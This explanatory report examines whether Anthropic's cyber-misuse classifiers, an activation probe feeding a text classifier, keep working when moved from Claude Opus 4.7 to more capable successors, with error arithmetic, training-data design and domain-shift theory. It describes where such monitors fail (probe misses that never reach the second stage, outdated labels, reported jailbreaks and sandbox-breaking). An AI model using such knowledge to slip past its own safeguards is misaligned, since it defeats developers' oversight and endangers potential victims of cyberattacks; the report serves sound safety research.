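# Whether classifiers that block prohibited cybersecurity requests on one AI model still work on a more capable successor

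## Testing the blocks on a weaker model first

Large language models that write and debug software can also find security flaws in it. This skill can help maintainers repair code, but it can also help intruders break in, so the companies that sell access to these models add safeguards. One safeguard is the classifier, a smaller AI system that reads users' requests and the model's responses and decides whether to block them. Because the classifier is separate from the model, its developer can retrain it or adjust how strict it is without changing the model, and can in principle use it with the next model.

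Developers replace their models every few months, and the replacements are usually better at attacking and defending computers, so it matters in practice whether a classifier still works on the next model. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, adopted a release plan in April 2026 that depends on classifiers still working after such a change.

### The April 2026 plan

In April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme that gave a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers access to Claude Mythos Preview, its most powerful model at the time. Anthropic did not release the model generally, saying that it limited access to keep the model from hostile users. In testing, Mythos Preview had found zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. ITPro reported that many were critical and that some had gone unnoticed for nearly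 three decades.

A week later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone. In the launch post, Anthropic described it as the first of the less capable models on which it would test new cyber safeguards, which automatically detect and block requests that suggest prohibited or high-risk use. Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks, partly because Anthropic had experimented during training with ways to reduce those skills specifically. Security professionals with legitimate work could apply to a new Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic explained that it was starting with a weaker model because "what we learn from the real-world deployment" would help it reach the point where it could offer everyone its Mythos-class models, the capability tier above Opus.

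Testing the classifiers on a weaker model first limits the harm from requests they miss, because the model gives an attacker less help than a stronger one would. It also exposes the classifiers to a variety of requests from live users that no internal test set contains. But people ask a model for things it can do, and Opus 4.7's cyber skills had been deliberately reduced. Attackers who wanted the hardest kinds of help had little reason to use it, so its traffic probably included few of the requests that matter most on a Mythos-class model.

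On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general use, together with Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted for selected organisations. Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had held Mythos back for four months. If that period ended with the release of Fable 5, it began in February, well before the public heard of Mythos.

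### A strong reading and a weak one

The question of whether the blocks carry over has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, if Anthropic had run the Opus 4.7 classifier on Fable 5 without retraining it or changing its settings, the classifier would have caught the same share of harmful requests as it did on Opus 4.7, without blocking more harmless ones. On the weak reading, the requests Anthropic collected on Opus 4.7, the mistakes it found there and the procedures it worked out made it easier to build a good classifier for Fable 5, even if that classifier was new.

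The strong reading is a claim about one piece of software, so a single well-measured drop in detection on the successor would refute it. The weak reading compares what happened with what would have happened if Anthropic had never deployed the safeguards on Opus 4.7, so almost any useful lesson is enough to make it true. A developer that can claim only the weak reading has to test its classifier again on every new model, because a good record on the old model does not show that the new one is safe to release.

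Anthropic's wording commits it only to the weak reading, that what the company learns will help. It did not promise that the Opus 4.7 classifiers would guard a later model, and it set no date or standard of performance. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Launches Opus 4.7 AI Model* (2026) likewise reported that findings from the deployment would inform the later release.

Anthropic's next step also fits the weak reading. For Fable 5, it widened the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that a developer deliberately blocks to miss fewer harmful ones, so it did not reuse the Opus 4.7 system unchanged. This does not prove that the older settings would have failed. A developer might widen the margin because each missed harmful request could do more damage on a stronger model, even if the classifiers detected such requests just as well as before.

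### Four categories of cyber use

When Anthropic returned Fable 5 to service after a suspension in June 2026, it published a detailed list of what its classifiers are supposed to detect. The recurring difficulty is dual use, meaning that the same skill or task can serve both attackers and defenders. Anthropic trains its classifiers to distinguish four categories, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly harmless.

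| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; malware development; sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; exploit development; finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block it until better controls can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other tools already find; testing cryptographic protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
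| Benign use | Secure coding; patch management; incident response | Allow it; any block is probably an error |

Some defenders regularly practise tasks in the prohibited category, such as evading detection tools or moving data out of a network. Anthropic prohibits these tasks anyway because attackers gain far more from the help than defenders do. In the high-risk category, the task alone often does not show whether a request is legitimate. A hired tester and a criminal may both want to break into a server, but they differ in who they are and whether they have permission. A classifier that reads only text cannot verify either, however well trained, so Anthropic pairs the blocks with verification programmes for organisations that can show who they are.

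The line between high-risk and low-risk vulnerability finding matters most for the move to a stronger model, because it depends on what other models can do. Anthropic counts a flaw as high-risk to find if other widely available models cannot easily find it. Its example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in a common piece of logging software. On Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks (ways of prompting that get a blocked behaviour past the safeguards), a jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in that month would be serious. One that led a model to the same output today would rate zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

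The same reasoning applies when the model changes and the other tools don't. If a user submits a large codebase and asks for its weaknesses, Opus 4.7 might find only what other tools would have found, which makes the request low-risk. Fable 5 might answer the identical request with a flaw that no other public model can find, which makes it high-risk. A classifier still using the Opus 4.7 labels would treat the request as low-risk on both models. For requests like this, the strong reading is doubtful even before anyone takes measurements. It could still hold for requests to write ransomware, which are prohibited whichever model receives them.

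### How to count the errors

Such a classifier typically scores each request, and the system blocks any that score above a threshold the developer picks. The classifier can miss a harmful request (a false negative) or block a harmless one (a false positive). Recall is the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags, so the miss rate is one minus recall.

The counts below are invented. They describe 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, under two settings of the same classifier.

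| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 90 | 97 |
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 3 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 198 | 990 |
| Harmless requests allowed | 9,702 | 8,910 |
| Recall | 90% | 97% |

Lowering the threshold catches seven more harmful requests but adds 792 false positives. Because harmful requests are rare in this example, most blocks fall on innocent users at either setting (198 of 288 at the higher threshold and 990 of 1,087 at the lower one). Widening the safety margin has the same effect as moving from the middle column to the right-hand one. It can keep recall high on a new model even when the classifier has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and the decline then shows up as extra false positives. Comparing a classifier across two models therefore requires both error rates, or recall at a fixed false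 positive rate.

Developers want a classifier because a model's own training does not stop every harmful request. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reported a test with 61 cyber-related coding requests that break its rules and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, each run ten times with no classifier in place. The small model Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the harmful requests and helped with 98.9% of the permitted ones, which is about 96 misses and 7 false positives in 610 runs of each kind. The much more capable Mythos 5.1 refused 88.5% of the harmful requests, but Opus 5.5 refused 81.0%, less than Haiku did, so greater capability does not reliably bring more refusals. All three models left between a tenth and a fifth of the harmful requests for other safeguards to stop.

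Such a test works because its designers know in advance which requests are harmful. In live use, nobody has that list. False positives produce complaints, but a harmful request that gets through looks like any other answered request unless someone later traces the harm back to it. Blocks are easy to count, but their number is a poor measure of recall. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cyber blocks on Fable 5.2, the November 2026 version, than on Fable 5.1, and said the newer safeguards were just as robust. Both could be true, because if the 1,087 blocks in the right-hand column fell by 60%, the remaining 435 could still include all 97 harmful requests. They could also include far fewer, and the drop in blocks alone can't distinguish the two cases.

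### Which models had the blocks

Opus 4.6, the immediate predecessor of Opus 4.7, launched with activation probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal numerical states instead of its text. Anthropic used them to flag possible misuse. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) and SC Media both reported real-time blocking only as something Anthropic might add. Fortune (2026) reported more firmly that the company was expanding its enforcement to include the ability to block malicious traffic. Because two accounts support the more cautious version, the table lists Opus 4.6 as having detection but no confirmed blocking at launch.

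For several later models, the best evidence is Anthropic's general statement, in the undated help page *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, that its Opus and Sonnet models block prohibited and high-risk cyber use. Table entries marked "By class" rest on this statement, which is weaker support for the models released late in the year.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Blocking cyber classifiers |
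|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February | Not confirmed at launch; probes for detection |
| Opus 4.7 | April | Yes, the first test of the new safeguards |
| Opus 4.8 | By June | Yes, by class |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | Yes, with a wider safety margin |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | Some safeguards lifted; selected organisations only |
| Sonnet 5 | 30 June | Yes, by class |
| Opus 5 | By September | Yes, by class |
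| Fable 5.1 | September | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | Looser safeguards; trusted organisations only |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Yes, by class |
| Sonnet 5.5 | September | Yes, by class |
| Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | Not confirmed; outside the Opus and Sonnet classes |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 November | Yes |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Looser safeguards; verified organisations only |

The April plan was about the step from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5, which crosses a whole capability tier. Fable 5 hands the requests that its classifiers flag to Opus 4.8 instead of simply refusing them, an arrangement known as fallback. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, across all topics. Sonnet 5 provides little evidence about moving to a more capable model, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) rates it far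 below the Opus models of the time at cyber tasks.

By autumn, the gap between the two tiers had narrowed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model matches Fable 5.1 on most work and carries the safeguards developed for the company's most capable models. Help Net Security reported that, on a benchmark of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards switched off, rediscovered 81.3%. An Opus model was therefore no longer a low-stakes model for testing blocks meant for a much stronger one.

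Three weeks after Fable 5.2 came out, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quoted the company's finding that they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic also delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, a separate step that Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* described as a precaution. Amodei did not say which classifiers fell short, and the company also runs them for biology, so his remark does not establish that the cybersecurity classifiers were inadequate. It does show that after seven months of live blocking on Opus 4.7 and its successors, Anthropic would not assume its existing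 classifiers were good enough for the next model.

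## What a blocking system learns and which parts can move

A blocking system includes a written list of forbidden uses, a store of example conversations and one or more trained classifiers. A developer can copy some of these parts to a new model unchanged, while others stop working when the model changes. Fable 5's system has both kinds, because one of its classifiers reads text and the other reads the model's internal activations.

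### How the system on Fable 5 decides

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes long lists of numbers, known as activations, and uses them to predict the next token. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the cyber safeguards use these activations as well as the text. They work in this order:

1. An activation probe scores all traffic from the model's activations.
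2. If the score is low, the conversation continues and the user notices nothing.
3. If the score is high enough to look suspicious, the probe escalates the conversation to a second classifier, a separate language model that Anthropic trained for this job.
4. The system combines the second classifier's output with the probe's and decides whether to block.
5. After a block in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and a notice tells the user so. Software that calls the model directly gets a refusal with a reason, unless its developer has switched on automatic fallback.

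Anthropic modelled this design on an earlier one that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that using two stages saves computation. A probe reuses numbers the model has already computed, so running it on everything adds almost no computation, whereas the second classifier is a language model that needs its own computing power. The first stage can also flag requests on weak evidence, because a flag leads to a closer check rather than a refusal. If a probe escalates 10% of harmless requests and the second stage blocks 1% of those, the system blocks only 0.1% of harmless requests.

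In this design, the text classifier first assesses the prompt, then checks the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes it. Checking throughout matters because a long cyber task may look harmless at the start. On ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models write exploits for known flaws in a browser component, Fable 5's safeguards raised a flag after 27 turns on average.

### The probe limits the whole system

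The text classifier never receives a request that the probe lets through. The recall of the two stages together is therefore a product:

system recall = probe recall × share of escalated harmful requests that the second stage blocks

If the probe escalates 98% of harmful requests and the second stage blocks 97% of those, the system's recall is 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.95. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the probe misses 20, the second stage releases about 29 of the remaining 980, and the system blocks about 951. Even a perfect second stage could block only 980, because the other 20 never reach it.

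Suppose the probe's recall falls to 0.90 on a successor and the second stage performs as before. The system blocks 873 of the 1,000 requests, so misses rise from 49 to 127. Retraining the text classifier could recover at most 27 of those misses, because the other 100 never reach it.

A developer can easily get the second factor in the product wrong by testing the text classifier alone. In such a test, the classifier might catch 970 of the 1,000 requests. The full system would then block 970 if the classifier's 30 misses include all 20 of the probe's misses, but only 950 if the two sets don't overlap. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and text classifiers appear to pick up different signals. This helps in the second stage, where the system combines both scores, because one classifier can catch what the other would miss. It does not help with requests that the probe scores low at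 the start, so a developer has to measure the whole system and not each stage separately.

### How Anthropic built the training data

To train its cyber classifiers, Anthropic first collected exchanges (a user's request and the model's reply) that break its rules. It then added altered versions that mimic the kinds of jailbreak that worried it most. Automated red-teamers, which are AI systems that attack the safeguards, produced further attacks, which Anthropic added to the training data over repeated rounds. Finally, it gave extra weight to long agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and takes many steps on its own, because these make widespread abuse possible.

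A classifier learns what harmful cyber work looks like from the first set of examples, and the altered versions help it recognise the same work when it is disguised. The automated attacks are more specific, because they show where one version of the system was weak when protecting one model. They will probably go out of date first, since a different model may respond to different attacks.

The system card does not give the source of the first exchanges. If Anthropic took them from live traffic on Opus 4.7, they would be the most direct link between the April plan and Fable 5, but they could equally have come from staff, contractors or other models.

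The weapons classifiers started instead from written rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution. The rules state in ordinary language what the model may and may not help with. For example, it may help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents. Anthropic generated artificial training conversations from these rules. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog used the same method to train two kinds of detector, probes and partly retrained language models. Labelled text can therefore train classifiers that work in quite different ways, which makes it easier to reuse than any single classifier trained on it.

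### What each part needs on a successor

| Part | What carries over | What the developer has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Rules against uses such as ransomware and sabotage | Rules that depend on what other models can do |
| Labelled exchanges | Requests and many of the labels | Labels that depend on the model's skill; the model's replies |
| Text classifier | Its weights, which can run unchanged | Tests on the new model's replies, and retraining if it does worse |
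| Probe | The training method and the training text | All of its weights |
| Threshold and safety margin | The method for choosing them | The numbers themselves |
| Staff's knowledge of attacks | Known attacks and the tools for generating more | The search for attacks that work only on the new model |

The written policy is the easiest part to copy, but changing it affects almost everything else. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked, then spent several weeks rewriting the constitution with advice from experts. It made new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests and dual-use research. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The guarded model was Fable 5 throughout, so the new rules alone required new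 data and a retrained classifier.

The policy also covers which users may make which requests. In October 2026 Anthropic replaced the single level of access in its Cyber Verification Program with three tiers, starting with Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. A system with several tiers has to consider the user's tier as well as whether the request is harmful, because the same exploit request may be allowed for one verified user and forbidden for another.

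#### Old labels and old replies

Developers can reuse the requests in a training set for a new model, but they would have to redo some of the labels. The clearest case is labels on requests to find software flaws, since these depend on what other models can find. In June Amazon researchers reported that they had got Fable 5 to identify flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic tested other models to judge how serious this was, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Relabelling old exchanges for a stronger model would take many such comparisons, and the labels would change again whenever a competitor released a better model.

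Exchanges recorded on a weaker model also contain that model's replies, and a successor may answer the same requests very differently. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser with no safeguards running. Opus 4.7 produced a full working exploit in 1.2% of trials, and Mythos 5 did so in 88.4%. A classifier trained on Opus 4.7's replies would have many failed attempts and very few finished exploits in its training data, yet finished exploits are what it most needs to recognise on the stronger model.

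Whether an exchange counts as harmful can depend on how capable the model is. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced Anthropic's weapons classifiers, includes the instructions graders used to judge red-teaming results. To count as harmful, a reply had to cover a minimum number of topics from a prepared list, and graders also considered its technical depth and whether it offered concrete steps. By that standard, a weak model's vague answer could pass as harmless while a detailed answer to the same request would not.

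A developer can fix much of this before release by sending the stored requests to the successor with its safeguards off and labelling the new replies. The updated data will still lack the requests that people will make only once a model can fulfil them.

#### The text classifier

The text classifier is a separate language model, so a developer can run it beside any other model without changing that model's weights (the numbers learned in training). Cunningham and colleagues built theirs from Claude Haiku 3.5 and later from Haiku 4.5, both small models, and used them to guard the larger Claude Opus 4. One classifier that they had trained to read users' prompts also worked well, without retraining, on prompts and replies together.

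In one comparison, their older system guarded Sonnet 3.7 and their newer one guarded Opus 4. They argued in a footnote that this difference mattered little, because earlier work had found that a system's strength depends mainly on its classifiers. This supports the idea that a text classifier can move to another model, but they did not test it by swapping the guarded models. Anthropic did swap models for a public bug bounty, putting Fable 5's text classifier on Opus 4.8 with a newly fitted probe. That moved the classifier from a stronger model to a weaker one, the opposite of what the April plan requires.

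#### The probe

In its simplest form, a probe computes its score from one formula:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one token, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results to get w·h, and then adds a fixed number b. The sigmoid function turns this total into a score between 0 and 1, with large positive totals close to 1 and large negative ones close to 0. Training finds the w and b that give high scores to harmful exchanges and low scores to harmless ones.

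The weights make sense only for the model that produced h. Suppose a model has just two activations, and a harmful request gives h = (2.0, 0.5). With w = (1.5, −1.0) and b = −1.0, the total is 3.0 − 0.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, and the score is about 0.82. If a successor represents the same information in the opposite order, the same request gives h = (0.5, 2.0). The old weights then give a total of −2.25 and a score of about 0.10, so the probe lets the request through. If the developer swaps the weights to w = (−1.0, 1.5), the score returns to 0.82.

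Real models have thousands of activations per layer, and ordinary training doesn't make two separately trained models arrange them in the same way. The successor may also have a different number of activations per layer, in which case the formula can't be applied. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are an exception because they share all their weights and so produce identical activations for identical text.

To refit a probe, a developer runs the labelled exchanges through the new model, records the activations and finds a new w and b. This takes little compute compared with training a language model. The developer must also choose again which layers to read. Cunningham and colleagues allow a probe to combine activations from several layers, and they average its raw scores over a run of neighbouring tokens so that a single odd token cannot trigger a flag. A developer can reuse these techniques on the new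 model, but the layer that worked best on the old model may not be the best on the new one.

Refitting matches the probe's weights to the new model, but it does not update the training text. If the developer refits on old exchanges, the new model's activations come from reading replies the old model wrote. The probe may then classify those exchanges very well and still perform worse on replies the successor writes.

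#### The threshold and the safety margin

A threshold is specific to one classifier, and after a refit, a score of 0.5 may correspond to a different level of risk. Developers therefore reuse the rule for choosing the threshold instead of the number. Cunningham and colleagues set their second-stage threshold so that the classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This rule keeps the flag rate on ordinary conversations steady across classifiers, but recall can still change. To check recall, the developer needs harmful exchanges from the new model.

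Because of the safety margin, a request has to look clearly safe to get through. In an invented example, a harmful request might score 0.60 on an old model and only 0.35 on its successor. A system that blocks everything above 0.50 would catch the request only on the old model, while one that blocks everything above 0.20 would catch it on both.

A wide margin protects against moderate errors, including those that a change of model introduces. It also limits the harm from minor jailbreaks, since a prompt that lowers the score slightly may only unblock a request in the margin that was never very dangerous. It does not help with a harmful request that the classifier scores as plainly safe.

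Developers can widen the margin by lowering the threshold or by labelling more borderline exchanges as harmful and retraining. Anthropic did not say which method it used for Fable 5. The difference matters for a successor because lowering a threshold takes minutes, whereas new labels require another round of training.

Fallback makes a wide margin easier to accept, because most users whose requests are wrongly blocked still get an answer from a weaker model. But the fallback model can also change. By August, Fable 5 was sending flagged biology requests to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. A better fallback model can give users more help with correctly flagged requests, unless its own safeguards stop it.

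#### What the staff know

People who have studied attacks on one model can try the same attacks on the next, with the same tools. Anthropic built an automated red-teamer from a version of Opus 4.7 trained to help with any request, and can direct it at Fable 5 or other models. Written records of attacks can also be reused. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. The company can now test every later model against that technique from the first day.

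Even with this knowledge, the safeguards for Fable 5 took a lot of work. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them. This suggests that the Opus 4.7 system needed more than minor adjustments, although much of the effort may have gone into covering more kinds of request.

### The newer design is cheaper but harder to move

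In the 2025 version of the weapons safeguards, every classifier took only text as input. Cunningham and colleagues describe one classifier that checked the user's prompt and another that checked the model's reply without access to the prompt. A developer could have attached both to a new model on the day the model was ready. The prompt classifier was especially easy to move because it did not depend on how the model answered.

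Some harmful replies look innocent without the user's prompt, so classifiers that read the two separately can miss them. The 2026 design therefore uses a classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt. This was more robust but needed about 50% more computing power than the two older classifiers. The team reduced this by adding a lightweight first stage, and then by using a probe for that stage. Anthropic puts the final overhead at roughly 1% of the computing power needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

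The probe greatly reduced the compute the system needed, but a developer cannot move it to a new model. Because the probe screens everything first, a developer that forgot to refit it, or refitted it on poor data, could lose most of the system's protection even with an excellent text classifier as the second stage. A text-only first stage would avoid this risk but would take more compute to run on every conversation. A developer could also use one temporarily while collecting enough of the new model's replies to fit a good probe.

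### How the Opus safeguards differed from Fable 5's

In its system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic says the model's cyber safeguards "rely on probe-based classifiers" and mentions users whose work these probes block. The card does not describe a separate text classifier, but it refers readers to the two-stage design, so Opus 4.8 may have had a second stage too.

The blocking rules for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were clearly different. The Opus 4.8 card lists three categories of misuse, and two of them, prohibited use and high-risk dual use, are blocked by default. The third, ordinary dual use, is allowed and includes searching for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 partly blocks. Members of the Cyber Verification Program could get the high-risk dual-use blocks on Opus 4.8 lifted, but according to Anthropic's help page, they cannot apply for access to prohibited uses. Anthropic recommended Opus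 4.8 for dual-use work that Fable 5 blocks.

Anthropic therefore changed the policy, the safety margin and the probe at the same time as the model. In the Fable 5 card, it lists the cyber classifiers among the model's "novel safeguards" and says it put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. If Fable 5 blocks more attacks than Opus 4.7, nobody can tell from that result alone how much of the old system's ability to detect attacks carried over.

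Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are a closer comparison, because the Opus 4.8 card calls the safeguards on both models Tier-3. On CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which models reproduce known software flaws, Opus 4.7 solved 73.1% without safeguards and 7.1% with them. Opus 4.8 solved 78.8% without safeguards and 1.0% with them. The blocks were more effective on the slightly more capable model, but the card does not say whether Anthropic had only refitted the probe or had also improved the training data and changed the threshold.

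## What theory predicts about transfer to a stronger model

A classifier's test results show how well it handles requests like those it was trained on. When a developer puts it in front of a stronger model, the requests change. This difference between training data and the data a classifier meets in use is called a distribution shift. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out that deployed safety classifiers rely on future requests resembling the ones used to calibrate them. Learning theory relates the errors a classifier makes after a shift to the size of the shift. Separately, researchers in cryptography and the theory of computation study what a filter can do when it is weaker than the model it guards.

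### What changes with the model

The mix of requests changes because people choose a model for what it can do. Suppose most harmful requests on Opus 4.7 asked for short pieces of malicious code. A Mythos-class model can work on a whole network for hours, so it attracts people who want that, and long tasks make up more of the harmful traffic. The classifier may have seen all these kinds of request before, just in different proportions.

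Even when users send the same requests, the replies change, because a stronger model finishes exploits that a weaker one only attempts. The difference grows over a long task, since each step builds on the result of the last. After twenty turns, two conversations that opened with the same words may have little in common, because only the stronger model has got past the first obstacle and far into the target system.

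The correct label for a request can also change, as it does for requests to find software flaws. Anthropic calls the high-risk kind "high-uplift vulnerability finding", where uplift is what a model lets a person do beyond what other available tools allow. A classifier that keeps the old labels will miss requests that became high-risk with the new model. If a competitor then releases a model that finds the same flaws, a classifier with the updated labels will produce false positives.

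This label is also hard to assign when the request arrives. A user who submits a codebase and asks for its flaws may not know whether it has any, and a classifier that reads only the prompt can't tell either. After the model replies, a classifier can read the flaw, but it still has to judge whether other models would have found it. Anthropic also says it wants to stop its models from finding very complex vulnerabilities that typically only top security experts can identify. This standard depends less on what competitors' models can do. Human expertise changes slowly, so labels based on complexity might stay correct through several model releases. The two standards will conflict once widely available models can match top experts.

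Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, give two common reasons why safety classifiers fail: the classifier learned a different policy from the one its user wants, which corresponds to changed labels, or the requests evolve, which corresponds to changed traffic. The changes can overlap. For a classifier that reads only prompts, better replies amount to a change of label, because a prompt that used to get a useless answer now gets a dangerous one.

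### A limit on the error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how much damage such changes can do. They call the data a classifier learned from the source and the data it meets later the target. Their example is a spam filter that learned from one group's email and now has to serve a new user. Here the source is traffic on Opus 4.7 and the target is traffic on Fable 5. Leaving out a term for the uncertainty of small samples, their bound is:

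target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + best joint error

Error is the share of all requests that the classifier gets wrong, including both misses and false positives. Source error is the classifier's error on the old model, which the developer knows from testing and which does not rise when the model changes.

The divergence measures how different the old and new inputs look to classifiers of a given type. Any two such classifiers disagree on some share of the old traffic and some share of the new traffic. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two shares, across all possible pairs of classifiers. It leaves out differences that no classifier of this type could respond to. A new mix of requests raises the divergence, and so do new replies if the classifier reads them.

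The best joint error is the smallest sum of source and target errors that a single classifier can achieve. If it is large, training on the old data alone is unlikely to produce a good classifier for the new model. Changed labels raise this error. Suppose 10% of requests ask for flaws in a codebase, and these requests are harmless on the old model but harmful on the new one. Nothing else changes, and the classifier reads only requests. Any answer it gives to one of these requests will be wrong on one of the two models, so the best joint error is at least 10%, even though the divergence is zero. A classifier that was perfect on the old model will misclassify 10% of requests on the new one.

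A developer can estimate the divergence without labels by training a separate classifier to tell old traffic from new. The more accurate this classifier is, the greater the estimated divergence. Ben-David and colleagues tried a simple version on Amazon reviews. They trained classifiers to judge whether reviews of books, kitchen goods and other products were positive, then tested them on clothing reviews. The classifiers made more errors when the reviews they had learned from were easier to tell apart from clothing reviews.

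The best joint error is harder to estimate because it requires labelled examples from the target, and a developer with enough of those could train on them directly. Unlabelled traffic can't show that some requests and replies now need a different label if they look the same as before. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves a related limit on correcting for a shift by giving more weight to some of the old examples. This correction can greatly improve the result on one task and badly harm it on another, even when the two tasks look identical in the available training data.

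Recall has the same problem. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) proposes ways to repair outdated probes without labels, but these are designed to correct only the false positive rate, which depends on how the probe scores harmless requests.

The bound is an upper limit on error, and often a very loose one. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance from clothing reviews was already well above one half, the error rate of random guessing. The bound also applies to overall error, which reveals little about misses when harmful requests are rare. If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, a classifier that blocks nothing has an error of only 1%. To study misses, a developer has to look at the harmful requests separately.

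### How a new mix raises the miss rate

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 99% on familiar harmful requests and 60% on a new kind, such as attacks that run for hours across a network. If the new kind makes up a share p of harmful requests, then:

miss rate = (1 − p) × 1% + p × 40%

The table applies this to 1,000 harmful requests. All the numbers are invented.

| New kind's share | Familiar requests missed | New requests missed | Miss rate |
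|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10 | 4 | 1.4% |
| 10% | 9 | 40 | 4.9% |
| 30% | 7 | 120 | 12.7% |
| 50% | 5 | 200 | 20.5% |

The classifier is the same in every row, but its miss rate rises about ninefold when the new kind grows from 1% to 30%. To bring the miss rate back to 1.4% with the new kind at 30%, the developer would have to raise recall on that kind from 60% to about 97.7%.

Testing on the old model would give little warning. A sample of 1,000 harmful requests from its traffic would include only about ten of the new kind, too few to measure recall on them, and overall recall would still be 98.6%. A developer who expected the new kind could write several hundred examples, measure recall on them separately and use the formula to predict the miss rate for any mix. This makes a changed mix easier to prepare for than changed labels. But the prediction fails if the developer did not think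 of the new kind, or if the new model's replies also change recall within each kind.

For the same example, the bound is about 30%, more than twice the actual error of 12.7%. It is the sum of three terms, calculated here on harmful requests only. The source error is 1.4%. Half the divergence can be as much as 29 percentage points, because that share of the traffic has moved from familiar requests to the new kind. The best joint error is zero, since a classifier that blocked everything would miss nothing. The bound is so high because it must also hold for a classifier that misses nearly all of the added requests.

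### How much the old data helps

On the weak reading of Anthropic's plan, data from Opus 4.7 only has to help in building the next classifier. Ben-David and colleagues analysed a similar case, in which a developer has many labelled examples from the source and a few from the target, and decides how much weight to give each. In their analysis, the old data is most useful while new labels are scarce. Once the developer has enough new labels, adding old data makes the result worse, because the mismatch outweighs the benefit of extra examples. The cut-off is:

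new labels = complexity of the classifier ÷ (distance between source and target)²

Complexity here measures how many different patterns a type of classifier can fit, and distance combines the divergence with the best joint error. In the paper's illustration, a complexity of 1,601 and a distance of 0.715 give a cut-off of about 3,130 labelled examples. Halving the distance would raise the cut-off to about 12,500. These figures are for a simple classifier that counts words, so they don't apply to one built from a language model. The relationship still suggests that old data stays useful longer after a small step, such as Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, than after a jump to a new tier.

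A successor also still receives the older kinds of request, which the old data covers directly. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a commercial guardrail that is retrained at every update on all the data its developers have kept. It stayed good at recognising early threats as the developers added new ones.

Even unlabelled traffic from the new model helps in adapting a classifier. Ben-David and Urner showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that adaptation can require very large samples even under favourable assumptions, but that in some settings most of the sample can be unlabelled. A developer gets unlabelled traffic in bulk as soon as people start using the model.

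Checking the finished classifier still takes new labels. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many labeled examples a developer needs to certify, with 95% confidence, that no more than 10% of the outputs a safety gate releases are wrong. If the true error rate is 5%, a single category needs 179 examples for an 80% chance of passing. Certifying fifty categories together takes 450 examples per category, or 13,407 per category if the true error rate is 9%. The same calculation works for a miss rate if the examples are harmful requests. A certificate applies only to data like the sample used to obtain it, so a developer would have to repeat the certification for each new model.

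### When the filter is weaker than the model

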